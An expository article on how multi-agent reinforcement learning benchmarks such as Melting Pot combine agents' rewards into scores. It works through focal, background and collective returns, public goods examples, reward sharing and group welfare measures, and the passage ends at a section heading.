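# Collective and individual return as metrics in multi-agent benchmarks

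## How a multi-agent benchmark turns many rewards into one score

A multi-agent benchmark is a collection of games in which several artificial agents act at once, together with a rule for scoring them. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When a game has only one agent, the natural score is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one play of the game from start to end. With several agents, each has its own total, so a researcher who wants to rank two learning algorithms has to decide which agents' totals count towards each algorithm's single score.

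*Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses self-driving cars to introduce the DeepMind benchmark suite of that name. Each car has an incentive to carry its own passenger as fast as it can, but when all of them do this, the road clogs and everyone is late. A manufacturer grading its fleet would have to choose whose journey times to count. The average for everyone on the road gives a car credit for letting others merge. The average for the manufacturer's own passengers gives credit for that only if those passengers somehow benefit, and the journey time of a single car is a narrower measure still. These scores measure different things, so collecting more data would not make them agree.

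The choice of whose rewards to add up matters only in some games. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) sort games by how far the players' interests coincide. When they coincide fully, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, so any sum or average over players puts outcomes in the same order. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the total over all players is always zero. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) gave this as a reason for not using the total as the score throughout *Melting Pot 2.0*, the enlarged second version of the suite. Most games in the suite are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The ranking of two agents in these games can depend on whose rewards the researcher adds up. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting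 (serving itself at the group's cost), though all do better if all cooperate.

### Four returns

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, the technical paper behind the suite, treat a game as a process with $N$ players. At each step every player sees part of the world and chooses an action. The actions together, with some chance, determine the next state, and each player gets a reward of its own. A player's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has seen and done so far. Write $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ for the policies of all the players, and $r_i^t$ for the reward of player $i$ at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps. The individual return is the expected total reward of one player:

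$$R_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i^t\right]$$

The other three returns are ways of adding these up. The collective return is the sum over everybody,

$$C(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(\pi),$$

and $C/N$ is the group's per-capita return. As long as the number of players stays fixed, the sum and the per-capita figure rank agents identically.

In Melting Pot's tests, the agents under evaluation usually fill only some of the seats, and fixed agents that they never met in training take the rest. Number the agents under test, the focal population, from 1 to $m$, and the fixed agents, the background population, from $m+1$ to $N$. The focal return and the background return are then

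$$F(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i(\pi), \qquad B(\pi) = \frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{N} R_i(\pi).$$

It follows that $C = mF + (N-m)B$. Two sets of agents can therefore earn the same focal return but leave the group with very different totals, with the whole difference coming from the background players' returns. What $F$ measures depends on $m$. When $m = N$, there are no background players and $F$ is the per-capita return of the group, while at $m = 1$ it is the individual return of one agent among strangers. Leibo and colleagues rank algorithms by $F$ and propose $B$ as a secondary measure, because harm to the background players may be a sign of what the same agents would do to people.

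Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two perspectives that fit these quantities fairly well. A researcher taking the individual perspective wants one participant to achieve its goals, while one taking the planner perspective wants some notion of welfare for the whole interacting population. Individual return fits the first perspective and collective return fits the second. Focal return falls somewhere between them, since it averages over the tested agents, as a planner would, but leaves everyone else out.

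### Clean Up and Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) presented the game now known as Clean Up. Players walk about a grid, see only the part of it near them, and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard some distance from a river. As waste builds up in the river, apple growth falls in proportion, and above a certain level of waste no apples grow. Each episode begins just past that level, so no apples grow until somebody cleans the river.

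Cleaning earns no points and works only at short range, so a player who cleans has to leave the orchard while others stay and eat. But if everyone stays in the orchard, nobody eats. Economists call something like the clean river a public good, a benefit open to everyone regardless of who contributed to it. The original game had five players, who could fine one another with a beam. Melting Pot's version has seven players, and a hit from the beam removes a player from the game for 50 steps.

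*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt this and other games to run much faster on graphics processors, then measured how much cooperators and defectors earn as the number of cooperators changes. In its version of Clean Up, apples grow only when at least three players cooperate. Once enough players cooperate, another player earns more by defecting than by joining them, which creates a temptation to free-ride.

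Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix is a spatial version of the textbook game. In the textbook version, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Here, players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and two players interact when one hits the other with a beam. Each player can see its own tokens but not the other's. A player's probability of cooperating is the fraction of its tokens that are "cooperate" tokens, so five "cooperate" tokens and one "defect" token give a probability of 5/6. Each player then receives its expected payoff from the textbook game. In Melting Pot 2.0, two pure cooperators get 3 each, two pure defectors get 1 each, and a pure defector who meets a pure cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

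A single encounter is enough to pull the returns apart. Every player in that version starts with one token of each kind. Let a background player gather four cooperate tokens, and let a focal player gather four tokens of either kind before the two meet. The formulas then give:

| The focal player gathers | Focal return | Background return | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| four cooperate tokens | 2.81 | 2.81 | 5.61 |
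| four defect tokens | 4.03 | 0.69 | 4.72 |

The defector ranks higher on focal return but lower on collective return. A whole episode is more complicated because players meet repeatedly and can respond to how others treated them. In the eight-player version, which has the suffix "Arena", they also choose whom to approach.

Raw scores from the 2021 and 2022 editions are not comparable because the rules differ. In 2021 the defector's prize was 4, and the player with the smaller payoff left the game for 200 steps of a 1,000-step episode, losing a fifth of its playing time as well as the points. In the 2022 Arena version, both players leave for 50 steps.

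### The reward an agent learns from and the metric that scores it

Researchers can train agents on one quantity and evaluate them on another. An agent learns from its training reward, while researchers compute the evaluation metric afterwards from the game's own rewards. Melting Pot fixes only the metric. It tested each learning algorithm in two forms and scored both on focal return. The selfish agent learns from its own reward, and the reward-sharing agent, which the paper calls "prosocial", learns from the group's mean reward.

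There is a whole range between these two forms. Guo and colleagues trained agents under a scheme in which players pass part of their reward to one another at every step. Up to a constant factor, player $i$ then learns from

$$u_i = r_i + \rho \sum_{j \neq i} r_j,$$

where $\rho$ is the worth to an agent of a point that goes to someone else, relative to a point of its own. At $\rho = 0$ the agent is selfish, and at $\rho = 1$ it shares reward fully.

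Their results for Clean Up show how much the training reward can differ from the metric. Selfish agents ended with a return of 0. Full sharing, where every agent learns from the group's total, produced 970. The best result, 1,780, came at $\rho = 0.5$, with 1,260 and 1,310 at the settings on either side. The standard deviation was 340 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 410 at $\rho = 0.75$, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but the advantage over full sharing is too large to be explained by that spread.

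Guo and colleagues point to two known difficulties to explain why agents do worse on the group's reward when they learn from exactly that reward. An agent that receives the same signal as everyone else can hardly tell which of its own actions earned it (the credit assignment problem), and it receives the reward even when it does nothing (the lazy agent problem). Giving each agent some weight on its own reward eases both problems. But full sharing did best in Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when a player gives them away. It scored 505, compared with 342 for the next best setting.

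A smaller difference between training and scoring remains even when an agent learns from its own reward and a researcher scores it on its own return, because learning algorithms usually discount future rewards. The Melting Pot agents used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value in training but its full value in the score. In Clean Up, the apples arrive well after the cleaning, so discounting overstates the value of harvesting relative to cleaning.

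### Two ideas of a cooperative agent

On one idea, an agent is cooperative if it gives weight to the welfare of others. The scheme above writes that weight down as $\rho$, but it can take other shapes. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

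Here $e_i$ is a running sum of player $i$'s rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. The $\beta$ term penalizes the player for being ahead of others, and the $\alpha$ term penalizes it for being behind. The paper compares these to guilt and envy, respectively. Hughes and colleagues scored the agents by collective return, among other measures. In Clean Up, guilt raised collective return but envy did not. In Harvest, a game about leaving enough apples for regrowth, envy helped far more, because envious agents punished those that took too much.

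So a concern with other players' rewards can help the group without being kind, and a kind concern doesn't always help. Guo and colleagues also trained agents to aim for a set proportion between others' reward and their own. At the altruistic extreme, some of them left apples unpicked in Harvest so that others could have them, which lowered the total harvest.

The other idea is that cooperation can depend on agents' skills, with their goals left unchanged. Dafoe and colleagues describe problems of cooperation as problems of finding ways to improve joint welfare, and they take agents' fundamental preferences as given. The relevant skills include understanding what others want, communicating, making credible commitments and building institutions. In one of their examples, a driver needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another driver is willing to make room, but only if the first will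 keep moving and not settle in front. If the first driver can commit to that, both are content with the bargain, even if neither cares about the other.

An agent that values its partner's welfare and one that is merely skilled at pursuing its own goals would behave alike in many situations, but they differ when exploitation is safe. If the partner always cooperates and never retaliates, the first agent keeps cooperating, provided it gives the partner's welfare enough weight, while the second defects. The Cooperative AI Foundation also stresses that an agent skilled at understanding others can deceive them, and that one able to bind itself to an agreement can bind itself to a threat. The foundation therefore reserves the term "cooperative capabilities" for capabilities that increase social welfare across a wide range of environments.

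The foundation also co-sponsored a 2023 Melting Pot contest, whose organizers tried to combine the two ideas. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) gives an informal working definition of a cooperatively intelligent agent as one with the "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare" across many environments and with many kinds of other agents. Social welfare here means the sum of all $N$ players' returns, the collective return $C$. However, the organizers computed the score by averaging the focal return $F$. They accounted for welfare by choosing test situations in which an agent can reach its goals while promoting the group's welfare. An agent could still reach its goals in other ways, and an entrant that earned the same focal return at the background players' expense would have received the same score.

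## One public goods game scored by each metric

The public goods game, from experimental economics, is similar to Clean Up but simple enough to score by hand. Each player starts with some points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and splits it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing.

Take four players who hold 10 points each and give either all or nothing, and let the experimenter double the pool. A point given turns into 2 points, so every player, the giver included, gets $a = 0.5$ of a point from it. Economists call $a$ the marginal per capita return. If player $i$ gives $c_i$, its payoff is

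$$u_i = 10 - c_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j.$$

In its general definition of the game, *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) requires $a$ to lie between $1/N$ and 1. Above 1, giving would pay for itself and there would be no dilemma. Below $1/N$, the group would lose by giving. With four players the limits are 0.25 and 1, and the payoffs are as follows:

| Number of givers | Each giver earns | Each keeper earns | Group total |
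|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| 4 | 20 | – | 80 |

A player who switches from giving to keeping always gains 5, and the group always loses 10.

Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023), in *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, used these numbers with about 200 adults in each of six countries, but let them give any number of tokens from 0 to 10. The all-or-nothing rule loses little because the payoffs are linear, so if giving one point raises a score, giving ten raises it ten times as much.

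### The size of the group that counts

Suppose one player gives one more point. It loses that point, and every player, itself included, receives $a$. Now add up the changes for any group of $m$ players that includes the giver. The group's total changes by

$$\Delta = ma - 1,$$

so giving raises the total when $ma > 1$. For one player's payoff, $m = 1$ and the condition is $a > 1$. For focal return, $m$ is the number of focal players. For collective return everybody counts, and the condition is $Na > 1$. (Dividing by $m$ to get a mean doesn't change the sign.) All three metrics weigh the same cost of one point against a gain of $a$ per player, and differ only in how many players' gains they include.

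With $a = 0.5$, each point given changes the total by −0.5 for a group of one, 0 for two, +0.5 for three and +1 for four. Two focal players with two strangers therefore earn the same total whether both give or both keep, so focal return cannot distinguish the two policies, even though giving would leave each stranger 10 points better off. A small change in $a$ breaks this tie. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a simulated four-player game in which each credit given returns 0.4 to every member. In that game, two focal players would together lose 0.2 for each credit they give, and three would gain 0.2.

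If the experimenter multiplies the pool by $r$, then $a = r/N$ and the focal condition becomes $m/N > 1/r$. With doubling ($r = 2$), giving therefore raises focal return only when focal players fill more than half the seats. The threshold differs in other games. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, groups of 10 or 100 people played with $a = 0.3$. Four focal players would gain by giving in either group, since $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$ exceeds 1, even though they would be a minority in both.

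Grimalda and colleagues also ran a version with nested groups, in which the best choice changes twice as the group that counts gets larger. Participants could keep a token, give it to an account shared by four local people, or give it to an account shared by those four and eight people from elsewhere. The experimenters doubled the local account and tripled the wider one. One token then returns:

| Token goes to | Return to the giver | Return to the local four | Return to all twelve |
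|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local account | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Wider account | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |

An agent scored on its own payoff should keep the token, one scored on the payoff of its local group of four should give it to the local account, and one scored on the payoff of all twelve should give it to the wider account. Under the local-group metric, giving the token to the wider account scores no higher than keeping it.

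Some evidence suggests that the intermediate threshold matters to people too. In *The role of peer reward and punishment for public goods problems*, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2020) had groups of 16 play with $a = 0.1$, so that each point contributed cost the giver 0.9 and produced 1.6 for the whole group. Players could then reward or punish all 15 others in one condition, but only the three others in their subgroup in another. Each point produced just 0.4 for that subgroup of four. Contributions were lower in the second condition, and fell between the first and second halves of the game only in that condition. When the researchers raised $a$ to 0.4, so that the subgroup gained 1.6 per point, contributions held up despite the subgroups. The samples were small (10 to 18 groups per condition, all in Japan), and the players were not told to maximize their subgroup's total.

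Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, reached the same threshold by considering agreements among self-interested people. He defined $k$ as the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by cooperating while everyone else free-rides. In the example, $k$ givers earn $5k$ each, against 10 if nobody gives, so two break even and $k = 3$, which is also the smallest $m$ for which $ma > 1$. Schelling's coalition members resent the free riders and need not care about each other, because an enforceable contract is enough. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, showed in theory that players may set up sanctioning institutions that govern only some of them. So if three focal players all give, their high focal return could come from concern for each other or from a bargain, and the score doesn't distinguish the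 two.

Concern for others can be measured on the same scale. An agent that puts weight $\rho$ on the reward of every other player gains from giving when $a(1 + \rho(N-1)) > 1$. It acts as if it fully counted the rewards of $1 + \rho(N-1)$ players, including itself. In the four-player game, it gives once $\rho$ exceeds 1/3, whoever the other players are.

### Three policies in two scenarios

In Melting Pot, a scenario is a game with a fixed set of background players and a fixed number of focal players. Agapiou and colleagues call a scenario resident mode when focal players outnumber background players, and visitor mode when background players outnumber focal players. In the visitor example here, one focal player joins three background players who always give. In the resident example, three focal players join one background player who never gives.

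Three policies compete: always give, never give, and give only when the focal players are in the majority. The example simply grants the third policy the knowledge of who else is focal, which a real agent would have to work out. The payoff table above yields these scores:

| Policy | Focal return, visitor | Focal return, resident | Focal average | Group per capita, visitor | Group per capita, resident | Group average |
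|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give | 20 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| Never give | 25 | 10 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 10 | 13.75 |
| Give in the majority | 25 | 15 | 20 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The third policy has the highest focal return, and the other two tie. Always giving has the highest per-capita return for the group, and never giving has the lowest by a wide margin. The two metrics rank different policies first only because of the visitor scenario, where the third policy gains 5 by keeping its points and each of the three givers loses 5 as a result.

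The ranking by individual return depends on whether other players' policies change with the tested agent's. If a researcher changes one agent at a time and holds the other three fixed, keeping is worth 5 more in every seat, so a policy of never giving ranks first. But if the other two residents run copies of the tested policy, each resident earns 15 by giving and 10 by keeping. Individual return then favours giving, even though it counts only the agent's own payoff. Leibo and colleagues included the extreme case, the universalization test, in which every player runs a copy of one policy. Each copy earns 20 if the policy gives and 10 if it keeps.

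That test cannot separate the first and third policies, because four copies are a majority and both policies give. A self-play score, the per-capita return of agents playing with their training partners, would not separate them here either. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for language-model agents: among copies of itself, an agent that responds to the stakes can play the same way as one that follows a fixed rule.

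The tie at 17.5 depends on giving the two scenarios equal weight. If a fraction $w$ of the scenarios are visitor scenarios, always giving has a focal average of $15 + 5w$ and never giving has $10 + 15w$. Never giving leads 21.25 to 18.75 when there are three visitor scenarios for each resident one, and always giving leads 16.25 to 13.75 when the proportions are reversed. The third policy stays ahead of both at any mix. Always giving ranks first by the group's per-capita return at every mix, so in this game the mix affects the focal ranking much more than the collective one.

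Rescaling can also change how much each scenario counts. *Beyond the high score* (2025) reports that the 2023 Melting Pot contest normalized each focal score against a range of baseline results, with 0 for the worst baseline and 1 for the best. Doing the same here does not change the order of the three policies, because the best and worst focal returns are 5 points apart in both scenarios. If they were 50 points apart in one scenario, that scenario would dominate a raw average, but after rescaling the two would count equally.

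Clean Up has close counterparts to both scenarios, but in one of them focal and collective return favour the same behaviour. When four focal players meet three free riders, the focal players must do all the cleaning, much as the three residents must do all the giving. When three focal players visit four altruists who clean regardless, more cleaning is wasted effort. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the visitors maximize social welfare there by eating apples, which also raises their own return. A visitor scenario separates the two metrics only if one more contribution still raises collective return. In the public goods example it always does, because each gift adds 10 to the group total however many others give. Schelling also drew cases with diminishing returns, including a road-rationing scheme whose total benefit peaks when about three-quarters of drivers take part.

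### Partners that stop giving

The three givers in the visitor scenario give regardless of what the visitor does. Suppose instead that the game lasts ten rounds and they all stop giving for good after a single defection.

| Partners | Visitor's policy | Visitor's total | Each partner's total | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give | Gives | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Always give | Never gives | 250 | 150 | 700 |
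| Stop after one defection | Gives | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Stop after one defection | Never gives | 115 | 105 | 430 |

The visitor who never gives earns 25 in the first round and 10 in each of the other nine, an average of 11.5 per round, compared with 20 for the visitor who gives. If these partners replace the three unconditional givers and the resident scenario stays the same, the focal averages become 17.5 for always giving, 10.75 for never giving and 13.25 for giving in the majority. Always giving, which had tied for last place, is now first. The scoring formula is the same, so the new ranking comes from the change of partners, and a published focal return means little without a description of them.

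A visitor that gives for nine rounds and keeps its points in the tenth earns 205, slightly more than if it always gave, because its partners have no later round in which to respond. An agent with $\rho$ above 1/3 would give in the last round as well. With these partners, a purely self-interested agent and one that values others therefore behave very similarly, and their returns differ by 5 points in about 200, compared with 50 points when the partners were unconditional givers.

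The scenarios for Coins, a two-player game in Melting Pot 2.0, produce the same reversal. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the partner's colour makes the partner lose 2. Against a partner that always cooperates or always defects, the focal agent scores best by ignoring colour. Against any partner that reciprocates, it scores best by taking only its own colour. The harshest of these partners retaliate for a long time after the focal agent takes a single coin of their colour. The game ends at a random time after step 300, which makes it harder to plan a last-minute defection.

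Reciprocating partners don't always protect themselves from free-riders, though. In one Clean Up scenario, two focal players visit five agents that clean when enough others are cleaning. Once the cleaning has started, the five keep one another cleaning, and Agapiou and colleagues note that the visitors can then free-ride safely. The partners in the worked example avoid this only because a defection by any one player makes them all stop cooperating.

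In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, partners can change the best policy without retaliating. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability $p$. The researchers enumerated every possible sequence of ten moves against scripted partners. Contributing nothing is the best response to partners who always contribute 0, because the target is out of reach, and to partners who always contribute 4, because they reach it alone. If the partners always contribute 2, the best response is to match them when $p$ is above one half, because the group misses the target without the sixth player's share. Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents that copied whichever model earned more, and the most successful model depended on the population. In a population of six, which is only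 enough for one game, the model that contributed least did best. In a randomly mixed population of 30, a model that contributed almost exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

### Learning, partial observation and unequal players

The worked example starts from finished policies, but a benchmark has to train them. If three residents each learn from their own payoff, each gains 5 points by keeping, whatever the other two do. Simple selfish learning would therefore tend to take them from 15 points each to 10, even though a researcher would later score them on a metric that favours giving. How fast contributions fall depends on how players respond to one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran two simple models in the same repeated public goods game. Conditional cooperators, who give more when others give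 more, went from contributing 0.48 of their endowment to 0.07. The contribution of a Roth–Erev learner, which repeats choices that have earned high payoffs, fell by only 0.03.

Players in the example also know exactly what everyone did. Schelling similarly assumed that people can see others' choices and adapt to them, but warned that this is a special and often especially easy case. He noted that nobody may be able to see or prove some choices, such as whether someone has fouled a public pond. Clean Up is close to the pond example because its players have a limited view. A partner that stops cleaning in response to a defection has to notice it first, and a player who is out of sight could be eating apples or cleaning another stretch of river. If partners misjudge this, a cooperative visitor could lose the 200 points that it earns with perfectly informed partners.

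Finally, the four players are interchangeable, so only the number of focal players matters. Suppose instead that each point given returns $a_j$ to player $j$. Giving then raises a group's total when $\sum_j a_j > 1$, summed over the group's members. If the returns are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the total is still 2, but two focal players gain by giving only if one of them is the player with 0.8. Melting Pot 2.0 has games with unequal roles, such as Allelopathic Harvest, where berries ripen faster when more of the map has the same colour. Half of the 16 players prefer red berries and half prefer green. In one scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve background players who plant green, and in another they join twelve who plant red. The same agents can expect a lower focal return in the first scenario, however well they adapt to the local convention.

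## Collective return and other measures of group welfare

Collective return counts a point the same whoever earns it. If one player loses 5 points and another gains 6, the total rises by 1, whichever player gains. This makes collective return a sensible measure of how much a group produces. Researchers also use it as a training reward, which causes learning problems that don't arise when they use it only for evaluation.

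### Training on the group's reward

Under full reward sharing, the game still works out a separate reward for each player at every step. The training program then averages these rewards and gives every agent the same number:

$$\bar r^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j^t$$

Each agent adjusts its policy to collect more of this average.

In the four-player public goods game, giving 10 points lowers the giver's own return by 5 and raises the group's total by 10, or 2.5 per player. Giving therefore lowers a selfish agent's training reward by 5 but raises a reward-sharing agent's by 2.5, whatever the other players do.

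Agents can also share only part of their reward. In the scheme that Guo and colleagues used, an agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, so another player's point has relative weight $\rho = (1-s)/(s(N-1))$. In the public goods game, switching to giving changes the agent's training reward by $5 - 10s$, so giving raises this reward only if players pass on more than half of what they earn. In Clean Up with seven players, $\rho = 0.5$ means that an agent keeps a quarter of the reward for each apple it eats and each of the other six receives an eighth.

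The amount of sharing that works best varies a lot between games. Guo and colleagues trained agents at five levels of sharing in nine games. Full sharing gave the highest return in five of them, and partial sharing in the other four, including Clean Up. In Coop Mining, $\rho = 0.25$ raised the return from 446 to 727, and further sharing added almost nothing. Agents in that game can mine iron alone for 1 point or mine gold together for 8 points each, so even a selfish agent has reason to cooperate. In the open version of Harvest, the same $\rho$ raised the return only from 67 to 70, while full sharing raised it to 420. In that game, eating the last apple in a patch stops it from regrowing for everyone, so a few greedy harvests can lower the collective return even when agents mostly hold back.

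### Credit assignment and lazy agents

An agent that shares reward has trouble telling which rewards it caused, and this credit assignment problem gets worse as the group grows. If seven agents in Clean Up share one reward, and their contributions to it vary independently and by the same amount, six-sevenths of the variation each agent sees comes from the other six. An agent can still learn which of its actions help, but it needs many more episodes to average out the noise.

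Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, studied teams that receive only a single joint reward and found two related failures. The first is spurious reward, where an agent is rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight and learns to repeat whatever it was doing at the time. The second is the "lazy agent" problem, which *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes as one agent being active while the other idles. This can happen when one agent learns a useful routine while the other is still acting more or less at random. Whenever the second agent tries something, it gets in the way and the team's reward drops, so it learns to keep still.

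A free-rider in a social dilemma earns more by doing nothing, but a lazy agent would raise its own training reward if it learned to do something useful. The lazy agent's idleness is therefore a failure of learning, not a conflict of interest. The two look the same to someone watching the game, and both lower collective return.

Sunehag and colleagues addressed these failures by splitting up the team's value function, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. Each agent $i$ gets a function $Q_i$ of its own observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$, and the team's value is their sum:

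$$Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

Training fits the sum of the agents' $Q_i$ to the team's reward. An agent's $Q_i$ separates good actions from bad ones if its choices affect that reward, and is nearly the same for every action if they don't. During play, each agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$. This also maximizes the estimated value for the team, because the sum is largest when every term is largest. In the paper's tests on several partially observed team games, agents trained this way did better than agents that learned from the joint reward without the split.

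Value decomposition that sums a separate term for each agent assigns an agent's cleaning the same value, for a given view of the map, whether that agent is the first cleaner or the third. This matters in Guo and colleagues' version of Clean Up, where apples grow only once three players cooperate. In their tests, agents trained with value decomposition cleaned about 14 river tiles, compared with 110 for agents that shared reward without it and 9 for selfish agents. The two reward-sharing methods also used different learning algorithms, so the decomposition may not explain the whole gap.

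Value decomposition was designed for teams in which each agent's contribution to the reward is unknown. Clean Up records which agent ate each apple, but averaging the rewards discards that information. Partial sharing keeps some of it, which is probably one reason it did so well in Clean Up.

### Reward sharing in stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether sharing could help an agent whose partner remains selfish. In a stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt or forage. In the paper's simulations, foraging always paid 1. Hunting paid 2 if both players hunted and a lower amount $g$ to a player who hunted alone. This is not a social dilemma, because a player who expects the other to hunt does best by hunting too. The risk of hunting alone keeps players from hunting.

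A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability $p$ should hunt when $2p + (1-p)g \geq 1$, which gives the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{1-g}{2-g}.$$

With $g = -2$ the threshold is 0.75. If the agent puts weight $\alpha$ on its partner's payoff and $1-\alpha$ on its own, the threshold for these payoffs becomes $(1-\alpha)p^*$. Full reward sharing between two players corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$, which halves the threshold to 0.375.

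Suppose that each player expects the other to hunt half the time. Two selfish agents would both forage, see each other forage, and become still less willing to hunt. If one of them shares reward, it starts by hunting. Its partner's estimate of how often it hunts then rises towards 0.75, while its own estimate of the partner falls towards 0.375 because the partner is still foraging. If the partner's estimate crosses its threshold first, both hunt from then on and get 2 points each instead of 1. If the sharing agent's estimate crosses first, both end up foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved more generally that the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting grows with either player's $\alpha$. In their simulations, one reward-sharing agent was almost as effective as two, though neither arrangement guaranteed success. Sharing also helped in several two-player grid games and an Atari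 game.

The reward-sharing agent can improve its individual return in a stag hunt, because both players rank the two outcomes in the same order. In the one-shot public goods game, the same training would lower its return, because it would contribute while its selfish partners kept their points.

The result is also weaker in larger groups. With five players in a star-shaped network, making the central player share reward could help a great deal. When everyone played with everyone else, even many reward-sharing agents sometimes made no difference. The same was true in a game where effort reduced a player's own payoff and the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's benefit. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warned against setting $\alpha$ close to 1, because an agent that nearly ignores its own payoff can learn a policy that is bad for itself and for the group's total. At $\alpha \leq 0.5$,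 an agent should sacrifice its own payoff only when the total rises.

### Equality, sustainability, minimum return and Nash welfare

A total leaves out who received the points and when. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives, and introduced four measures for an early version of Harvest. Efficiency is the collective return divided by the length of the episode. Peace is the average number of players who are not in a time-out after a hit from another player's beam. The equality index is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

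$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N\,C}\sum_{i<j}\lvert R_i - R_j\rvert$$

The sum runs over every pair of players, and $C$ is the collective return. The index equals 1 when all returns are the same and $1/N$ when one player gets everything. It is undefined when the returns sum to zero, as with selfish agents in Clean Up, and hard to interpret when some returns are negative.

Sustainability is the average time at which players collect rewards. If $t_i$ is the average step at which player $i$ receives a positive reward, then

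$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\right].$$

A group that harvests steadily through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, far more than a group that strips the orchard at the start.

Perolat and colleagues trained selfish agents and tracked all four measures. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents harvested poorly, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was high. As the agents got better at harvesting, sustainability collapsed, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to hit one another with the beam, which removed the victim for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples recovered, and efficiency rose slightly above its original level while peace kept falling. Efficiency was therefore about the same when the agents were unskilled and peaceful as when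 they were skilled and fighting. Inequality was higher on maps where agents could shut others out of part of the orchard.

Two further measures concentrate on the players who do badly. The minimum return is simply $\min_i R_i$. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} R_i\right)^{1/N}$$

Nash welfare, the product of the players' returns, is highest for a fixed total when everyone earns the same, and it falls to zero if anyone earns nothing. Raising one player's return from 5 to 10 points increases it by the same factor as raising another's from 10 to 20.

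Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, used a family of scores that connects these measures. With positive returns and a parameter $q$, the score is

$$W_q = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i^{1-q}}{1-q},$$

with $\sum_i \log R_i$ in its place at $q = 1$. At $q = 0$ this is the collective return. At $q = 1$ it ranks groups as Nash welfare does, and as $q$ grows without limit the ranking approaches that of the minimum return. A higher $q$ gives more weight to low earners.

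For the public goods game, the measures come out as follows:

| Number of givers | Sum | Equality | Minimum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.85 | 5 | 11.40 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.833 | 10 | 14.14 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.893 | 15 | 17.04 |
| 4 | 80 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The sum of returns and Nash welfare rise with each additional contributor. The minimum return drops when the first player contributes, because that player's return falls from 10 points to 5. Equality is perfect when all four players contribute or none do. Training agents on the minimum return or on equality alone would therefore discourage the first contribution, even though everyone would be better off if all four contributed.

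### When equality costs output

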